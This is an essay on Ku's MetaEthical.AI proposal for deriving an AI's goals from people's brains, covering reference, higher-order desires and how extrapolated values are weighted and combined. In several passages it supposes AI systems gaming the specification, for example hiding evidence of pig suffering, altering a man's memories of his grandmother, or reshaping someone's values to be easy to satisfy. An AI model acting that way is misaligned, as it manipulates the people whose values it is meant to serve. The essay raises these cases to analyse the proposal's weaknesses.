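On a rival view, a mental state gets its content partly from its causal links to a person's surroundings. Hilary Putnam gave the best-known argument for this in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975). He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes has a different chemical formula, XYZ. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry, a person on Earth and their double on Twin Earth could have been alike inside in every relevant way, yet the person on Earth used "water" for H2O while their double used it for XYZ.

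Ku's account is consistent with this. Both people have a concept like "the clear liquid that fills the lakes here and causes these sensations", but each person's sensations refer to themselves, so the description picks out different liquids. Elms are a harder case. Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech by their appearance, but by "elm" he still meant elms. A defender of descriptions can say that he thought of elms as the trees that experts call "elms". The content of his thought would then depend on other people's knowledge, and the program would have to find those people to learn what he wanted planted in his garden.

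Twin Earth also raises the question of how an AI should apply a person's descriptions to futures it could bring about. Suppose Ben thinks of coffee as "the usual cause of this taste", and the AI can replace all the world's coffee with a synthetic drink that tastes the same. If it applies his description afresh in each future, the synthetic drink will count as coffee. If it keeps the description tied to what it picks out now, the replacement will deprive him of coffee. Ku refers readers to Chalmers's two-dimensional semantics, which keeps track of both ways of applying a concept. Keeping the reference fixed seems safer for most goals, since the AI can't then satisfy someone by changing what their words refer to, but it would be wrong for Ben if he cares only about the taste.

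In the discussion of Ku's 2021 talk, a commenter argued that what goes on inside a system can't determine its goals. A simple thermostat contains a metal spring that bends with temperature and opens or closes a switch. If the switch closes in the cold and controls a heater, the thermostat keeps the room warm. If it controls an air conditioner instead, the thermostat makes a cold room colder. The same device therefore appears to have opposite goals depending on what it is connected to. The commenter thought the same was true of people. If a new superintelligence first met a person whose brain's pleasure centres were under constant electrical stimulation, it might conclude that humans value pleasant brain states. If it first met people in their ancestral environment, it might conclude that they value nutritious food or healthy babies, though the brains are much the same.

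Ku replied that the simplest systems refer only to their own sensory states. She said people refer to external things because of how they reason about causes, not because their states have a different kind of external cause. She suspected that the commenter held a causal theory of reference. The commenter denied this and asked whose standards decide that one explanation is better than another.

Ku's reply works better for people than for thermostats. Suppose Ana is cold and turns a dial that she believes controls a heater, but an electrician has connected it to the air conditioner. Her beliefs about the dial make it clear that she wants to be warm and has made a mistake. A view that read her goal from the wiring would imply that she wanted to be colder. A thermostat has no beliefs about what its switch does, so Ku would have to say that it has no goal for the room, which seems acceptable.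 But parts of the brain resemble thermostats. A newborn that cries when hungry probably has no model of how crying brings milk. The program's restriction to adult brains removes only some such cases, since adults keep many of their reflexes.

### How many things fit the description

"The cause of these sensations" doesn't pick out one thing, because every cause has causes of its own. The flicker comes from activity in Ana's retina, which is caused by light from the fire, which was lit by a match. Requiring a *common* cause of all four sensations rules out the retina, which has no part in the crackling, but not the match. Choosing the nearest common cause doesn't pick out the fire either, because everything that reaches Ana from the fire passes through a thin shell of space around her body. If we knew the full state of that shell at every moment, learning about the fire wouldn't help us predict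 what she will feel, so the nearest common cause would be the shell.

We would normally prefer the fire because it is a much simpler explanation. One fire accounts for the light, heat, sound and smoke, and for what will happen if Ana walks around it, whereas a description of the shell would have to list each of these separately. But simplicity doesn't rule out every strange reading. In *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020), the philosopher J. Robert G. Williams discusses the "bubble puzzle", in which an interpreter can make sense of everything someone does by giving them beliefs and desires that concern only a bubble around them. On this reading, Ana believes that signals reach the edge of the bubble just as they would if there were a world outside, and she cares only about what happens inside.

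That reading is only a few words longer than the ordinary one, and it can make Ana's beliefs just as coherent and her actions just as rational. An AI that accepted it could satisfy her wish for pigs not to suffer by hiding all signs of their suffering from her.

Williams rules out the bubble interpretation by requiring the right interpretation to make a person reasonable as well as coherent. A reasonable person believes what their evidence supports, and Ana's evidence doesn't suggest that the world ends a few metres away. Ku's list has no such requirement, so she has to rely on the small difference in length or add a theory of good evidence. Williams also starts with more than Ku does, because he holds that perceptual states represent whatever they have the biological function of responding to. The most basic contents are therefore already about the outside world.

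Defining many terms together doesn't remove the ambiguity. The mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928 that if a theory consists only of the claim that some things stand in some relations with a certain structure, we can make it true of any large enough collection by choosing suitable relations. Ku's descriptions are harder to satisfy because they specify causation and refer to particular sensations. Hänni still expected that some convoluted, unnatural meanings would probably always fit a theory very well. He suggested restricting the search to features that have proved useful to a trained network.

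His main example is a method by Burns and colleagues (2022) for finding a feature inside a language model that represents truth. The method searches for a feature that gives a statement and its negation opposite values, each close to true or false, and the feature it found matched the truth fairly well. But Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proved that arbitrary features can meet the same conditions. When they added either "banana" or "shed" to each prompt at random, the method often found a feature that tracked the added word. The same problem arises for utilities. Hänni notes that the expected value of any quantity obeys the formal rules for expected utility, so a search based on those rules alone might find expected rainfall instead.

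### Other minds and numbers

Many things Ana cares about don't cause her sensations in any simple way. For example, she cares about a pig's pain, but "the cause of this squeal" refers to movements in the pig's throat. Since Ku is a functionalist, she can build the concept of pain from the role that Ana's own pain plays. Injury produces a state in Ana that makes her cry out and pull away, and the concept applies to any state with a similar role in another body. It easily covers other people's pain, but the match is looser for pigs and looser still for crabs, so the program needs some measure of how similar a role has to be. Ana may never have thought about crabs, but the AI would have to decide whether her wish covers them.

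Abstract objects can't cause sensations, so the program has to use logic to explain how brain states can be about them. "There are two fires nearby" is easy to interpret, since it means there is one fire nearby, another fire nearby, and no others. "There are infinitely many primes" is harder because it seems to be about the numbers themselves. Ku could interpret it as a claim about what follows from certain axioms, though this commits her to a disputed philosophy of mathematics. Promises and property are more important for an AI's goal, and she can probably define them by their roles in people's behaviour and expectations. She has a separate account of "ought" and "right", based on how a person reasons about what to do.

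### When a concept matches nothing

Ku assumes that the program already has a suitable world model. If that model describes every particle, it has no variable called "pig", but it includes any arrangement of particles that makes up a pig. It is hard to decide which arrangements count. Peter de Blanc studied a related problem in "Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems" (2011), where an agent replaces its model of the world and has to restate its old goal in terms of the new model. He proposed a translation that makes the two models behave as similarly as possible. One reader of Ku's code worried that the closest match in the world might not be what people want to refer to.

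Suppose Ben wants to avoid offending his late grandmother's spirit. He believes the spirit has her personality, knows what he does and can be hurt by it. If the program finds nothing that fits this description well enough, it leaves out his wish. If it selects his memories of her, which do have something of her personality, an AI could satisfy his wish by changing those memories so that she seems easier to please. If it selects the wishes she had when she was alive, the AI should help him respect them. The program could also simulate Ben learning that there are no spirits and compute what he would care about then, but it would still have to work out what his new concepts referred to.

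Ku favours finding a match where possible. Discussing consciousness, she argued that if the physical facts don't fit our idea of it, we should conclude that consciousness is different from what we thought, not that it doesn't exist. She added that if there were no conscious suffering, a utilitarian who cares only about pleasure and pain would seem to have to conclude that nothing matters. This gives the utilitarian a strong reason to hope for a match, but someone who cares above all about spirits could argue the same way. The program needs a threshold for how many of a person's beliefs about a thing can be false before their concept refers to nothing, and how important the concept is to the person doesn't settle what that threshold should be.

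A practical AI would learn its own world model, and its categories might not match ours at all. The philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, imagine a system that searches medical, weather and traffic records to find out why people in a community are dying younger. It identifies a crucial factor that no human word or phrase describes, linking some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent high-pressure system. They also imagine a map-making system that keeps redesigning its maps until people can't recognise them as representations of anything.

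They suggest two ways to communicate with such a system, and both could also help an AI represent human values. The first is to find a concept that is similar, overlaps with the original or plays the same role. A loose match is often good enough for conversation, but it is riskier as a goal, because an AI that pursues the substitute may bring about situations in which the two concepts differ. The second is to acquire the missing concept. If the AI has no category for pigs, it can add one and stipulate that it applies to whatever Ana's concept applies to. An intension of the kind Ku describes would supply the rule for this, provided that Ana's brain contains a definite rule for cases she has never considered, such as a pig in a computer simulation.

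## Finding the standards by which a person revises their values

Ku's program looks for what Leo's preferences are about and for the standards he would use to decide whether to keep those preferences. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* describes these standards as the factors people try to get right when they decide what to value, or even how to decide. A program that found only the preferences would be a preference learner. It might report that Leo wants cigarettes when he is stressed, and an AI that relied on the report would bring him some without considering whether his own standards would lead him to stop wanting them.

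In the decision algorithm, these standards are higher-order utility functions. The algorithm uses its ordinary, first-order utility function to choose actions and a higher-order one to choose changes to its own preferences or methods. A decision about such changes is optimal, in Ku's sense, if it maximizes higher-order utility.

### Leo's craving, written out

Suppose staying healthy is worth 5 to Leo and the taste of a cigarette is worth 2. When he is stressed, a craving adds 6 to the value of smoking.

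| Situation | Smoke | Refrain | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 2 | 5 | refrains |
| Stressed | 2 + 6 = 8 | 5 | smokes |

These first-order utilities explain all of Leo's smoking, but they include the craving as one more thing he values. His objection to the craving appears only in a higher-order utility function, H, which scores the first-order utilities he might have.

| Utilities Leo could have | Smoke when stressed | Refrain when stressed | H |
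|---|---|---|---|
| His present ones | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| The same without the craving | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| The same without the concern for health | 8 | 0 | −10 |

H explains why Leo asks a doctor for a treatment to end the craving but refuses a hypnotist's offer to stop him worrying about his lungs, even though the hypnotist would end his inner conflict just as well.

However, his first-order utilities could also explain both choices. Leo is calm when he sees the doctor and expects to be healthier without the craving, so he may want the treatment only as a means to health, like buying running shoes. The philosopher Gary Watson points out another ordinary motive in *Free Agency* (1975): an unsatisfied desire can be unpleasant enough to give someone a reason to get rid of it.

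To find H, the program has to look for choices in which these motives make no difference. Suppose two treatments cost the same, and both stop Leo smoking and spare him any discomfort. One removes the craving, and the other leaves it but makes him unable to act on it. If he prefers to lose the craving, he probably cares about which desires he has. The program can then change his concern for health in its causal model of his brain and check whether he still prefers to lose the craving.

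| Why Leo wants to lose the craving | Choice between the two treatments | If he stopped caring about health |
|---|---|---|
| It is a means to health | has no preference | would no longer want to lose it |
| He simply dislikes having it | prefers to lose it | would still want to lose it |
| He rejects desires that work against things he cares about more | prefers to lose it | would no longer want to lose it |

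The last row is closest to what we would ordinarily call a standard, because it applies to much more than cigarettes.

Finding H could also repair some mistakes from earlier steps. Because the program favors rational interpretations, it leaned toward the reading on which Leo wants to smoke when he is stressed. If it also finds that he wants to lose this desire, an AI that helps him revise his values will help him quit, much as it would have on the other reading. But the program could misread H too, and might choose a weak version of it that Leo already satisfies.

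### Wanting to want

Harry Frankfurt gave the classic account of higher-order desires in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), which Watson reprinted in *Free Will* (1982). Frankfurt imagines two drug addicts with the same physical condition, both of whom always give in. One hates his addiction and struggles against it. He wants the drug and also wants to refrain, but he wants the desire to refrain to be the one that moves him. The other addict may have the same two conflicting desires, but he doesn't care which one moves him. Frankfurt calls someone like this a "wanton", and puts young children and all non-human animals in the same class. A wanton can still reason well about how to get what he wants.

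Frankfurt distinguishes wanting to have a desire from wanting it to govern what one does. He describes a doctor who treats addicts and wants to crave the drug so that he can understand them. The doctor has no wish to take the drug, and may arrange things so that he can't. If Ku's program used every second-order desire as a standard for revising values, it would imply that the doctor ought to value the drug. It should use only desires for particular preferences to guide one's choices, which Frankfurt calls "second-order volitions".

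David Lewis, in *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), uses a similar case to explain what it is to value something. Roughly, he holds that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He argues that we value what we desire to desire. Desiring something isn't enough, because a thoughtful addict may desire his high and yet place no value on it. By Lewis's definition, Leo values not smoking even while he is lighting a cigarette.

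The desire to desire has to be for its own sake. If someone offered Leo £1,000 to start liking opera, he might want to like it without thinking any better of opera. Lewis and Ku also idealize people differently. Lewis uses the same ideal conditions for everyone, in which we imagine as fully as possible what living with the thing in question would be like. Ku has each person revise their values by their own standards, which might include imagination but also consistency or loyalty to a tradition.

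### Reflective equilibrium

Ku guesses that in humans these standards amount to reflective equilibrium, a method John Rawls made famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). We start with the moral judgments we are most confident in, made when we are calm and have nothing to gain, and look for principles that would explain them. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, we revise one or the other.

We could write a crude version of this as a higher-order utility function that ranks consistent sets of commitments by how little a person has to give up to reach them. Suppose Ana holds, with strength 6, the principle that it is wrong to cause serious pain for a minor pleasure. She also judges, with strength 4, that there is nothing wrong with eating pork. Once she learns that pig farming causes serious pain, she can't keep both, so she gives up the judgment because she holds it less strongly. If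 Ben holds the same principle with strength 3 and the same judgment with strength 7, he gives up the principle. A real person would also look for a compromise, such as buying pork only from farms that treat pigs well.

Ana and Ben follow the same rule but reach different answers. A commenter on *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* worried that removing people's distortions would leave them all alike, with nothing personal in their values. Ku replied that people could share a norm and still differ, because the norm might take a person's current state into account. Reflective equilibrium is one such norm.

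Critics of Rawls have objected to this feature. Richard Brandt argued that making a person's opinions consistent doesn't make them more credible if they had no credibility to begin with. Ku doesn't need to answer him, because her specification is neutral about what the higher-order standards are. If Ana's brain tests her values against scripture instead, the program will do the same.

### What gives a higher-order desire authority

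Leo wants to smoke, and he also wants not to want to. Frankfurt sides with the higher-order desire, but Watson asks why we should. A second-order desire is still a desire, so it only adds one more to the conflict. Leo could be a wanton about his second-order desires, not caring which of them wins. Suppose he wants to lose the craving but also wants to be a relaxed person who can smoke without guilt. If only a higher desire can settle this, he needs a third-order one, and the same question arises about that.

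Frankfurt saw the problem and answered that a person can commit to a desire so decisively that no question about higher orders remains. Watson thinks this is arbitrary if it only means refusing to consider higher-order desires. Leo can decide to stop asking whether he should want to quit without having answered the question. Watson adds that if commitment is what matters, a person could just as well commit to a course of action, and we wouldn't need higher orders at all.

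Watson instead distinguishes valuing from desiring by the source of the motive and its role in a person's thinking. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet, yet see nothing good in doing so, not even a slight good outweighed by other considerations. Watson identifies a person's values with the principles and aims that they would, in a cool and honest moment, describe as making up a good and defensible life. He also thinks people mostly deliberate about what is worth doing, and only occasionally about which desires to have.

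Ku can accept much of this. Her program can look for whatever actually guides Leo when he decides what to value, without giving a desire authority just because it is of a higher order. But a program that searched only for attitudes towards preferences might miss some of what it needs. When Ana wonders whether to give up pork, she is probably thinking about pigs, and her reasons for changing her preferences may be the same as her reasons for not eating pork. The program would have to count her judgment that a pig's pain matters as part of how she decides what to value.

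The regress of criteria is harder to avoid. A commenter asked Ku how she would determine whether a higher-order criterion was itself a distortion. She replied that we can call a criterion irrational only by applying another criterion, or the same one if it applies to itself. Watson similarly says that a person can reject some of their principles only from the standpoint of other principles they hold, and that someone who rejected all of them would have no standpoint left.

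This stops the regress, since a brain has only a finite number of standards and some of them will apply to themselves. But a standard can easily pass its own test. "Keep only the values that survive reflection" may survive reflection, and "never change your values" forbids its own removal. If Leo's brain contains both rules, each supports itself and opposes the other, so the program needs some further fact about him to settle the conflict. An obvious candidate is which rule has influenced his past decisions more, but using that would let the strongest desire win, which is what Watson objected to.

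Ku also said that a criterion the person ends up rejecting isn't a distortion. She compared it to a prima facie reason, which counts but can be overruled. Suppose Ana has a rule against breaking with family customs as well as her rule about unexamined preferences. The rule about customs might be overruled when she decides whether to eat pork every day, but still decide whether she refuses her grandmother's Christmas ham. A program that deleted the rule the first time it was overruled would get the second case wrong.

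### Standards that someone else put there

In the introduction to *Free Will*, Watson raises a problem that he thinks affects both his own account and Frankfurt's. The citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a state that conditions people from infancy, might want exactly the desires they have. They would have no conflict between levels, but we would hesitate to say that their standards are their own.

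Ordinary upbringing can have a milder version of this effect. Watson describes someone who learned as a child that divorce is always wicked and still recoils from it, despite seeing no reason to stay married. The aversion sounds like a moral judgment and may bring guilt, but Watson classes it with appetites because it persists whatever the person now thinks. A program reading this person's brain would have to detect that the rule about divorce produces guilt but doesn't guide their decisions about what to value.

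Status is also a likely source of standards. In the discussion of Ku's 2021 talk, a commenter suggested that the social games people play shape much of their morality, and can even make them want to freeze their views against further reflection. Ku replied that this was no problem for her theory, because it follows only the paths on which a person reasons correctly from their fundamental norms. Her reply covers someone with sound standards whose opinions have shifted towards their friends' opinions, but not someone who absorbed the standards themselves through these social games. She defines a distortion as a change in values that the person's higher-order criteria didn't govern, so a standard that was already in place when the program read the brain doesn't count as a distortion.

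The program could still discard such a standard if the person had another that counted against it, such as a rule against trusting beliefs that someone drilled into them. Many people seem to have a rule like this, but Huxley's citizens might not, and the program would then faithfully extrapolate their conditioning. It couldn't avoid this by rejecting every standard with an outside cause, because all our standards came from genes, parents, friends or something else we didn't choose.

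### Whether people have such standards

Watson concedes that it is something of a fiction to say that most people have a coherent plan of life, but he thinks we all have some principles we are willing to defend.

People report wishes about their own desires. In a 2022 survey by the US government, about 68% of adult smokers said they wanted to quit and 53% had tried in the past year, but only about 9% had recently succeeded. Fong and colleagues (2004) found that about 90% of smokers in four countries said they wouldn't start if they could live their lives again. Most of these smokers may just want to be healthy, and some may be repeating what they think they ought to say. In *A Liberal Account of Addiction*, Savulescu and Foddy argue that addictive desires are just strong, regular appetites, and that we don't know whether an addict values anything more than satisfying them. If they are right,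 Frankfurt's unwilling addict may be rarer than philosophers assume.

"When Choices Are Mistakes" (Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck, 2022) gives better evidence that people have preferences about how to decide, and that these standards can change their decisions. Participants picked rules that they wanted their choices between gambles to follow, for example that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. They then made choices, some of which broke those rules. When they saw the conflict, many changed their choices to fit the rule, although they could have dropped the rule instead. But the experiment only covered gambles for money, and the experimenters supplied the rules.

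Moral standards of this sort may be weaker. Jessie Sun and Geoffrey Goodwin (2020) found that people were less interested in improving their moral traits, such as honesty, than in changing traits like anxiety. They may have thought they were already honest enough.

The most worrying evidence is that people can be tricked into defending moral views they have just rejected. In 2012, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked 160 people to rate their agreement with moral statements on a paper survey. A concealed patch on the form then reversed the meaning of two statements, so that someone who had agreed that the government should be allowed to monitor citizens' email now appeared to have said it should be forbidden. When the experimenters asked participants to explain their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversal, and about half argued clearly for the opposite of what they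 had originally said. In a later study of political attitudes, Strandberg and colleagues (2018) found that people's views shifted towards the false answers and that some of the shift remained a week later.

Ku could fairly reply that these participants had a false belief about what they had written, and that the program would correct it. But the belief could only have had this effect if their attitudes were weak or their standards allowed them to defend either side. If people find reasons equally easily for whichever view they think they hold, we can learn little about their standards from the reasons they give.

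Jonathan Haidt made the related argument in 2001 that moral reasoning mostly comes after the judgment and serves to defend it. He described people who condemned a story about consensual incest between a brother and sister, and who held to their verdict after running out of reasons. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) found that many people didn't believe the story's assurance that nobody was harmed. When the researchers counted that disbelief and the view that incest is wrong in itself as reasons, hardly anyone was left without one.

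Even if Haidt is right, Ku is looking for the standards people implicitly apply, not the reasons they give. In an experiment by Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), participants judged it worse to harm someone as a means than to cause the same harm as a side effect, but usually couldn't cite this difference when they explained their answers. This supports the idea that people apply implicit principles, which a program that read their brains might find where an interviewer wouldn't. But this principle is for judging actions, and the experiment doesn't show that people have implicit principles for revising their values.

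If Ana has a definite standard, it should lead her to the same conclusion whichever example she considers first. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) gave professional philosophers moral dilemmas in different orders, then asked them about the general principles involved. The order affected the philosophers' verdicts. It also affected which principles they endorsed afterwards, apparently because they adjusted their principles to fit their judgments, as Rawls recommends.

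A standard can also change with mood. Watson notes that some desires affect a person's judgment while they last. When stressed, Leo might sincerely say that smoking is worth it, then regret saying so an hour later. Watson's solution is to trust what the person thinks when calm. This seems sensible, but the program can't adopt it without adding a standard of its own. To avoid that, it would have to find that Leo himself gives more weight to what he thinks when he is calm.

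### Overlap without a universal norm

Ku expects human standards to overlap, but she thinks development and environment leave subtle differences between them. *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* describes the problem any such differences create for theories like Lewis's. If a value is whatever we are all disposed to value, and people's dispositions differ, there may be no values. If each person instead has their own values, nothing is a value without qualification, only a value for a particular person. Ku accepts separate values for each person and relies on a later step to combine them.

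Smith (1989), writing in the same symposium as Lewis, hopes for something stronger. He says an act is right if a person would desire to do it after reasoning from valid moral principles, and he thinks all rational creatures who reasoned this way would have the same desire. His example is a principle of limited altruism, which says that if someone is in pain and we can relieve it, we have some reason to do so. If this principle is valid, a person who knows that a stranger is in pain and could easily help, but has no desire to, violates a norm of reason. Smith leaves open whether any such principle is valid. Lewis thought that calling a disposition to value the right things "rational" only redefined the word.

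Suppose Tom could help the stranger, but none of his standards gives him a reason to. Smith would say that Tom is reasoning badly if the principle is valid. Ku's program would find no mistake, because it can test Tom's values only against standards in his own brain. It might reach Smith's answer if one of those standards were that he should reason correctly, and if correct reasoning included limited altruism. The program would then need an account of correct reasoning that goes beyond consistency and choosing effective means, and Tom's brain might not contain one.

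## Extrapolating the values and combining them

Ku first designed the program to find Ana's standards, apply them to her present values and report the result, but she came to think that brains are too messy for this. To apply Ana's rule about unexamined preferences directly, the program would have to determine how much thought is enough, whether thinking while tired counts, and what to do when the rule conflicts with her respect for family customs. Her brain may not contain answers to these questions yet. It would work them out when the questions came up, using her memory and imagination, so the program has to simulate Ana facing the questions and record what she decides.

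Any simulation has to put Ana in particular circumstances, though, and these influence her too. She might meet a persuasive farmer, or sleep badly for a month. Ku's solution is to simulate every possible continuation and combine them in what she calls a "parliamentary procedure". According to the final specification in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, a social welfare function merges the utility functions of all the continuations, and each continuation has a weight that depends on three things:

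- Optimality of prescriptions is how well Ana's decisions about what to value, or how to decide, satisfy her higher-order utility functions.
- Agential identity is how free the continuation is of changes in value that those functions did not govern.
- Likelihood is how probable the continuation is.

### Three futures for Ana

Suppose Ana could keep eating pork as she does now, buy it only from good farms, or give it up. Suppose also that the program considers only three continuations and multiplies the three factors to get each one's weight. In the first continuation, she thinks the matter through. In the second, she visits a well-run farm and is impressed. In the third, she makes friends who mock vegetarians and gradually comes to share their attitude. The numbers and the multiplication are only illustrative.

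| Continuation | Ranking, best first | Optimality | Identity | Likelihood | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks it through | give up, good farms, as now | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.243 |
| Visits a farm | good farms, give up, as now | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.144 |
| Mocking friends | as now, good farms, give up | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.040 |

Ku says we might think of a social welfare function as choosing a "center of gravity" between utility functions. With rankings, a simple way to do this is the Borda count, a voting rule that averages the positions each outcome receives. Each ranking gives 2 points to its best outcome, 1 to the middle one and 0 to the worst. We multiply each ranking's points by the weight of its continuation, then add up the results for each outcome. Giving up pork, for example, scores 2 × 0.243 + 1 × 0.144 = 0.630.

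| Outcome | Score if the friends' continuation has identity 0.2 | Score if it has identity 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Give up pork | 0.630 | 0.630 |
| Good farms | 0.571 | 0.691 |
| As now | 0.080 | 0.320 |

With the original weights, an AI would help Ana give up pork. If we raise the identity of the friends' continuation to 0.8, its weight becomes 0.160, and the AI would help her find better farms instead. The ranking reverses when the identity exceeds 0.495.

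So we would need a good reason to choose 0.2 over 0.8. The lower number seems right if Ana picked up her friends' attitude the way people pick up an accent. But if one of her standards is to take seriously the opinions of people she trusts, some of the change was her own doing, and the higher number might be fairer.

Likelihood is useful because if the program divided one continuation into a thousand nearly identical ones, they would share its probability and together have the same influence on the result. But likelihood also lets Ana's surroundings affect what she counts as valuing. If she moves to a town where nobody questions eating pork, the future in which she thinks it through becomes less probable, although it satisfies her standards just as well. In the example, if all three continuations were equally likely, giving up pork would lead good farms by only 0.780 to 0.777.

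The program would also have to use the probabilities from before the AI acted. Otherwise the AI could arrange Ana's life so that she would probably end up with values that were easy to satisfy, as Yudkowsky's "Do what I want" AI did when it made its programmer want iron atoms.

### What counts as a distortion

Ku added agential identity because simulating so many futures could produce values far from those of the person the program started with. She wants the result to reflect that person's dispositions, not those of "a stranger or a funhouse mirror distortion". Many philosophers share the intuition behind this. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* traces the appeal of desire-based theories to the thought that we should judge someone's life by that person's own criteria. In *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, Loeb (1995) similarly asks why people would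 care about their own good if it were unconnected to their motivations.

When a commenter asked how the program would recognise a distortion, Ku mentioned noise, biases and mere associations, but said these were only examples. Under the definition, all that matters is whether the person's higher-order criteria governed the change.

Her causal models suggest a way to test for this. The program could alter Ana's standards in the simulation, rerun the same future and see whether her values still change. If she would come to share her friends' attitude whatever her standards were, her standards did not govern the change.

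However, many harmless changes would fail this test. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) imagines someone who has no desire for pineapple but will love it once they taste it. The new desire comes from the taste rather than from any standard. Ku could say that this person always wanted pleasant tastes and has only learned that pineapple is one. That seems right for pineapple, but it works less well for someone who has a child and comes to love them, because the parent's love doesn't come from an earlier desire to love whichever child arrived.

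Perhaps most people have a standard that favors such attachments, in which case the change counts as governed after all. It wouldn't be enough for the parent to be glad afterwards, because brainwashed people may be glad too.

The definition also treats present and future accidents differently. Ana may like pork because she associates it with childhood meals. This taste is part of the brain the program starts with, so the program keeps it unless one of her standards counts against it. If she acquired a taste for lamb in the same way next year, the program would treat that as a distortion. The commenter who said that one person's bias may be another's taste could reasonably ask why the date matters.

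Ku would probably answer that the correction for distortion is meant to cover only the influence of the circumstances in which the program happens to simulate a person, not everything irrational about them. Her theory also has to start from some particular person, and the obvious choice is the one who exists now. This explains the different treatment, but the theory still favours whatever accidents had already happened when the program read the brain.

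### When the order of arguments matters

Richard Chappell raised a harder problem for Yudkowsky's view in 2008. Suppose there are several ways to correct Bob's moral opinions, and each would lead him to a different conclusion that no further argument could change. Chappell thought there would then be no fact about which conclusion was Bob's true value. He suspected that such cases were very common, and that with the right schedule of information almost anyone could come to make radically different moral judgments.

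Ana might be like this. Suppose she hears one argument about the suffering of pigs and another about how shared meals hold her family together, and the one she hears first affects how she understands the other. If she hears about the pigs first, she permanently ranks giving up pork highest, good farms second and eating as she does now last. If she hears about her family first, she permanently adopts the reverse ranking. Both futures satisfy her standards equally well and are equally likely, so each gets half the weight.

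| Outcome | Pigs first | Family first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up pork | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Good farms | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| As now | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The program reports a three-way tie for Ana, as it would for someone who doesn't care what they eat, although she cares a great deal in both of her futures. An AI with this goal would have no reason to prefer one outcome to another, and might choose whichever required the fewest resources.

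Averaging supplies the definite answer that Chappell thought was missing. It would also be a sensible way to hedge if one of Ana's futures were the right one and we didn't know which. But if Chappell is correct, there is no fact about which future is right, and the average is just a policy for settling a disagreement between two people she could become. The program hides that disagreement if it passes on only the final ranking.

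It could also pass on the spread of answers across Ana's futures. An AI that knew where those futures diverged could avoid irreversible steps on those questions and leave her more room to decide. Her standards might also narrow the spread. If she thinks the order of arguments shouldn't matter, futures in which she hears both arguments many times, in different orders, would satisfy her standards better and get more weight. This won't help if she still settles on different answers in those futures, or if she has no opinion about order. The professional philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment presumably thought that order shouldn't matter, but it still affected the principles they endorsed.

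### Could anyone know enough?

Philosophers have long debated a simpler kind of extrapolation. On a full-information account, what is good for Ana is roughly what she would want for herself if she fully understood her situation and the lives open to her, both intellectually and imaginatively. Norlin (1995), in a review of Rosati's work on the subject, calls this better-informed self an "Ideal Advisor". Versions of the idea go back at least to John Stuart Mill, who proposed that we rely on the preferences of people who have experienced both things they are comparing.

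Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. To judge what it is like to live as an Amish farmer who has never considered any other life, the advisor would have to experience that life, including the farmer's ignorance of the alternatives. An advisor who remembers being a stockbroker can't do this. If the advisor forgets, they can have the farmer's experience but can no longer compare it with the stockbroker's.

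Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's broader point that the limits this theory removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Murphy compares this to Michael Sandel's objection to Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. Sandel thought that such people would be too detached from what makes choosing possible.

Connie Rosati's objections concern the advisor's character and authority. In *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), she observes that we often think we could evaluate our options effectively if we had enough information about all of them at once. She doubts that a single person could have it, because a person's character affects how their life seems to them. A bold advisor can't fully appreciate a shy person's life, and an advisor who became shy would no longer fully appreciate a bold person's. It is also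 unclear why Ana should listen to someone so different from her.

Rosati adds that full-information accounts identify a person with their current motivations, and so can't properly answer questions about what kind of person to be. Someone may have an ideal that conflicts with most of what currently moves them. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies by suggesting that we count personal ideals among a person's motivations. Ku in effect does this already, because her higher-order utility functions can contain such ideals and the extrapolation relies on them.

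Her use of many continuations also avoids part of Sobel's problem, because no simulated Ana has to understand every life. She can be a farmer in one continuation and a stockbroker in another, and the program collects both rankings. But then nobody has compared the two lives. If Ana the farmer ranks farming first only because she has never seen a city, the points she awards still count as much as those from any other continuation.

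Ana may have a standard that she should know the alternatives before she decides. The program would then give the farmer's continuation a lower score for optimality and look for futures in which she knows both lives. Sobel and Rosati think nobody could have such a future. Ku can settle for futures in which Ana knows more than she does now but not everything, but the result will then depend on how much her standards penalise what she still doesn't know.

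### Why improve a person's desires at all?

David Enoch challenges the motive for this step. In *Why idealize?* (2005), he compares idealizing a person's desires to repairing a watch. We put fresh batteries in a slow watch because the time doesn't depend on what it shows. If the time were whatever your watch displayed, a slow watch would be as good as any other. Enoch thinks philosophers who say our desires make things good for us similarly lack a reason to correct those desires. They can't plausibly use actual desires, because a woman may desperately want to marry someone who will make her miserable. But if they improve her desires first, they seem to assume there was already a right answer that her improved desires would match.

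Sobel replied with an example about tasting ice cream. To find out which flavour someone likes best, we might ask them to rinse their mouth between samples, make sure they are equally hungry each time, and vary the order. We do this to learn how they respond to the ice cream itself, without the lingering taste of toothpaste, and not because one flavour is best regardless of their taste. Similarly, we inform a person's desires so that those desires respond to what an option is really like. Sobel also points out that nobody who wanted to rig the answer would choose a procedure whose result is so hard to predict. This defence applies even better to Ku's program. Enoch was not persuaded, and responded with *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

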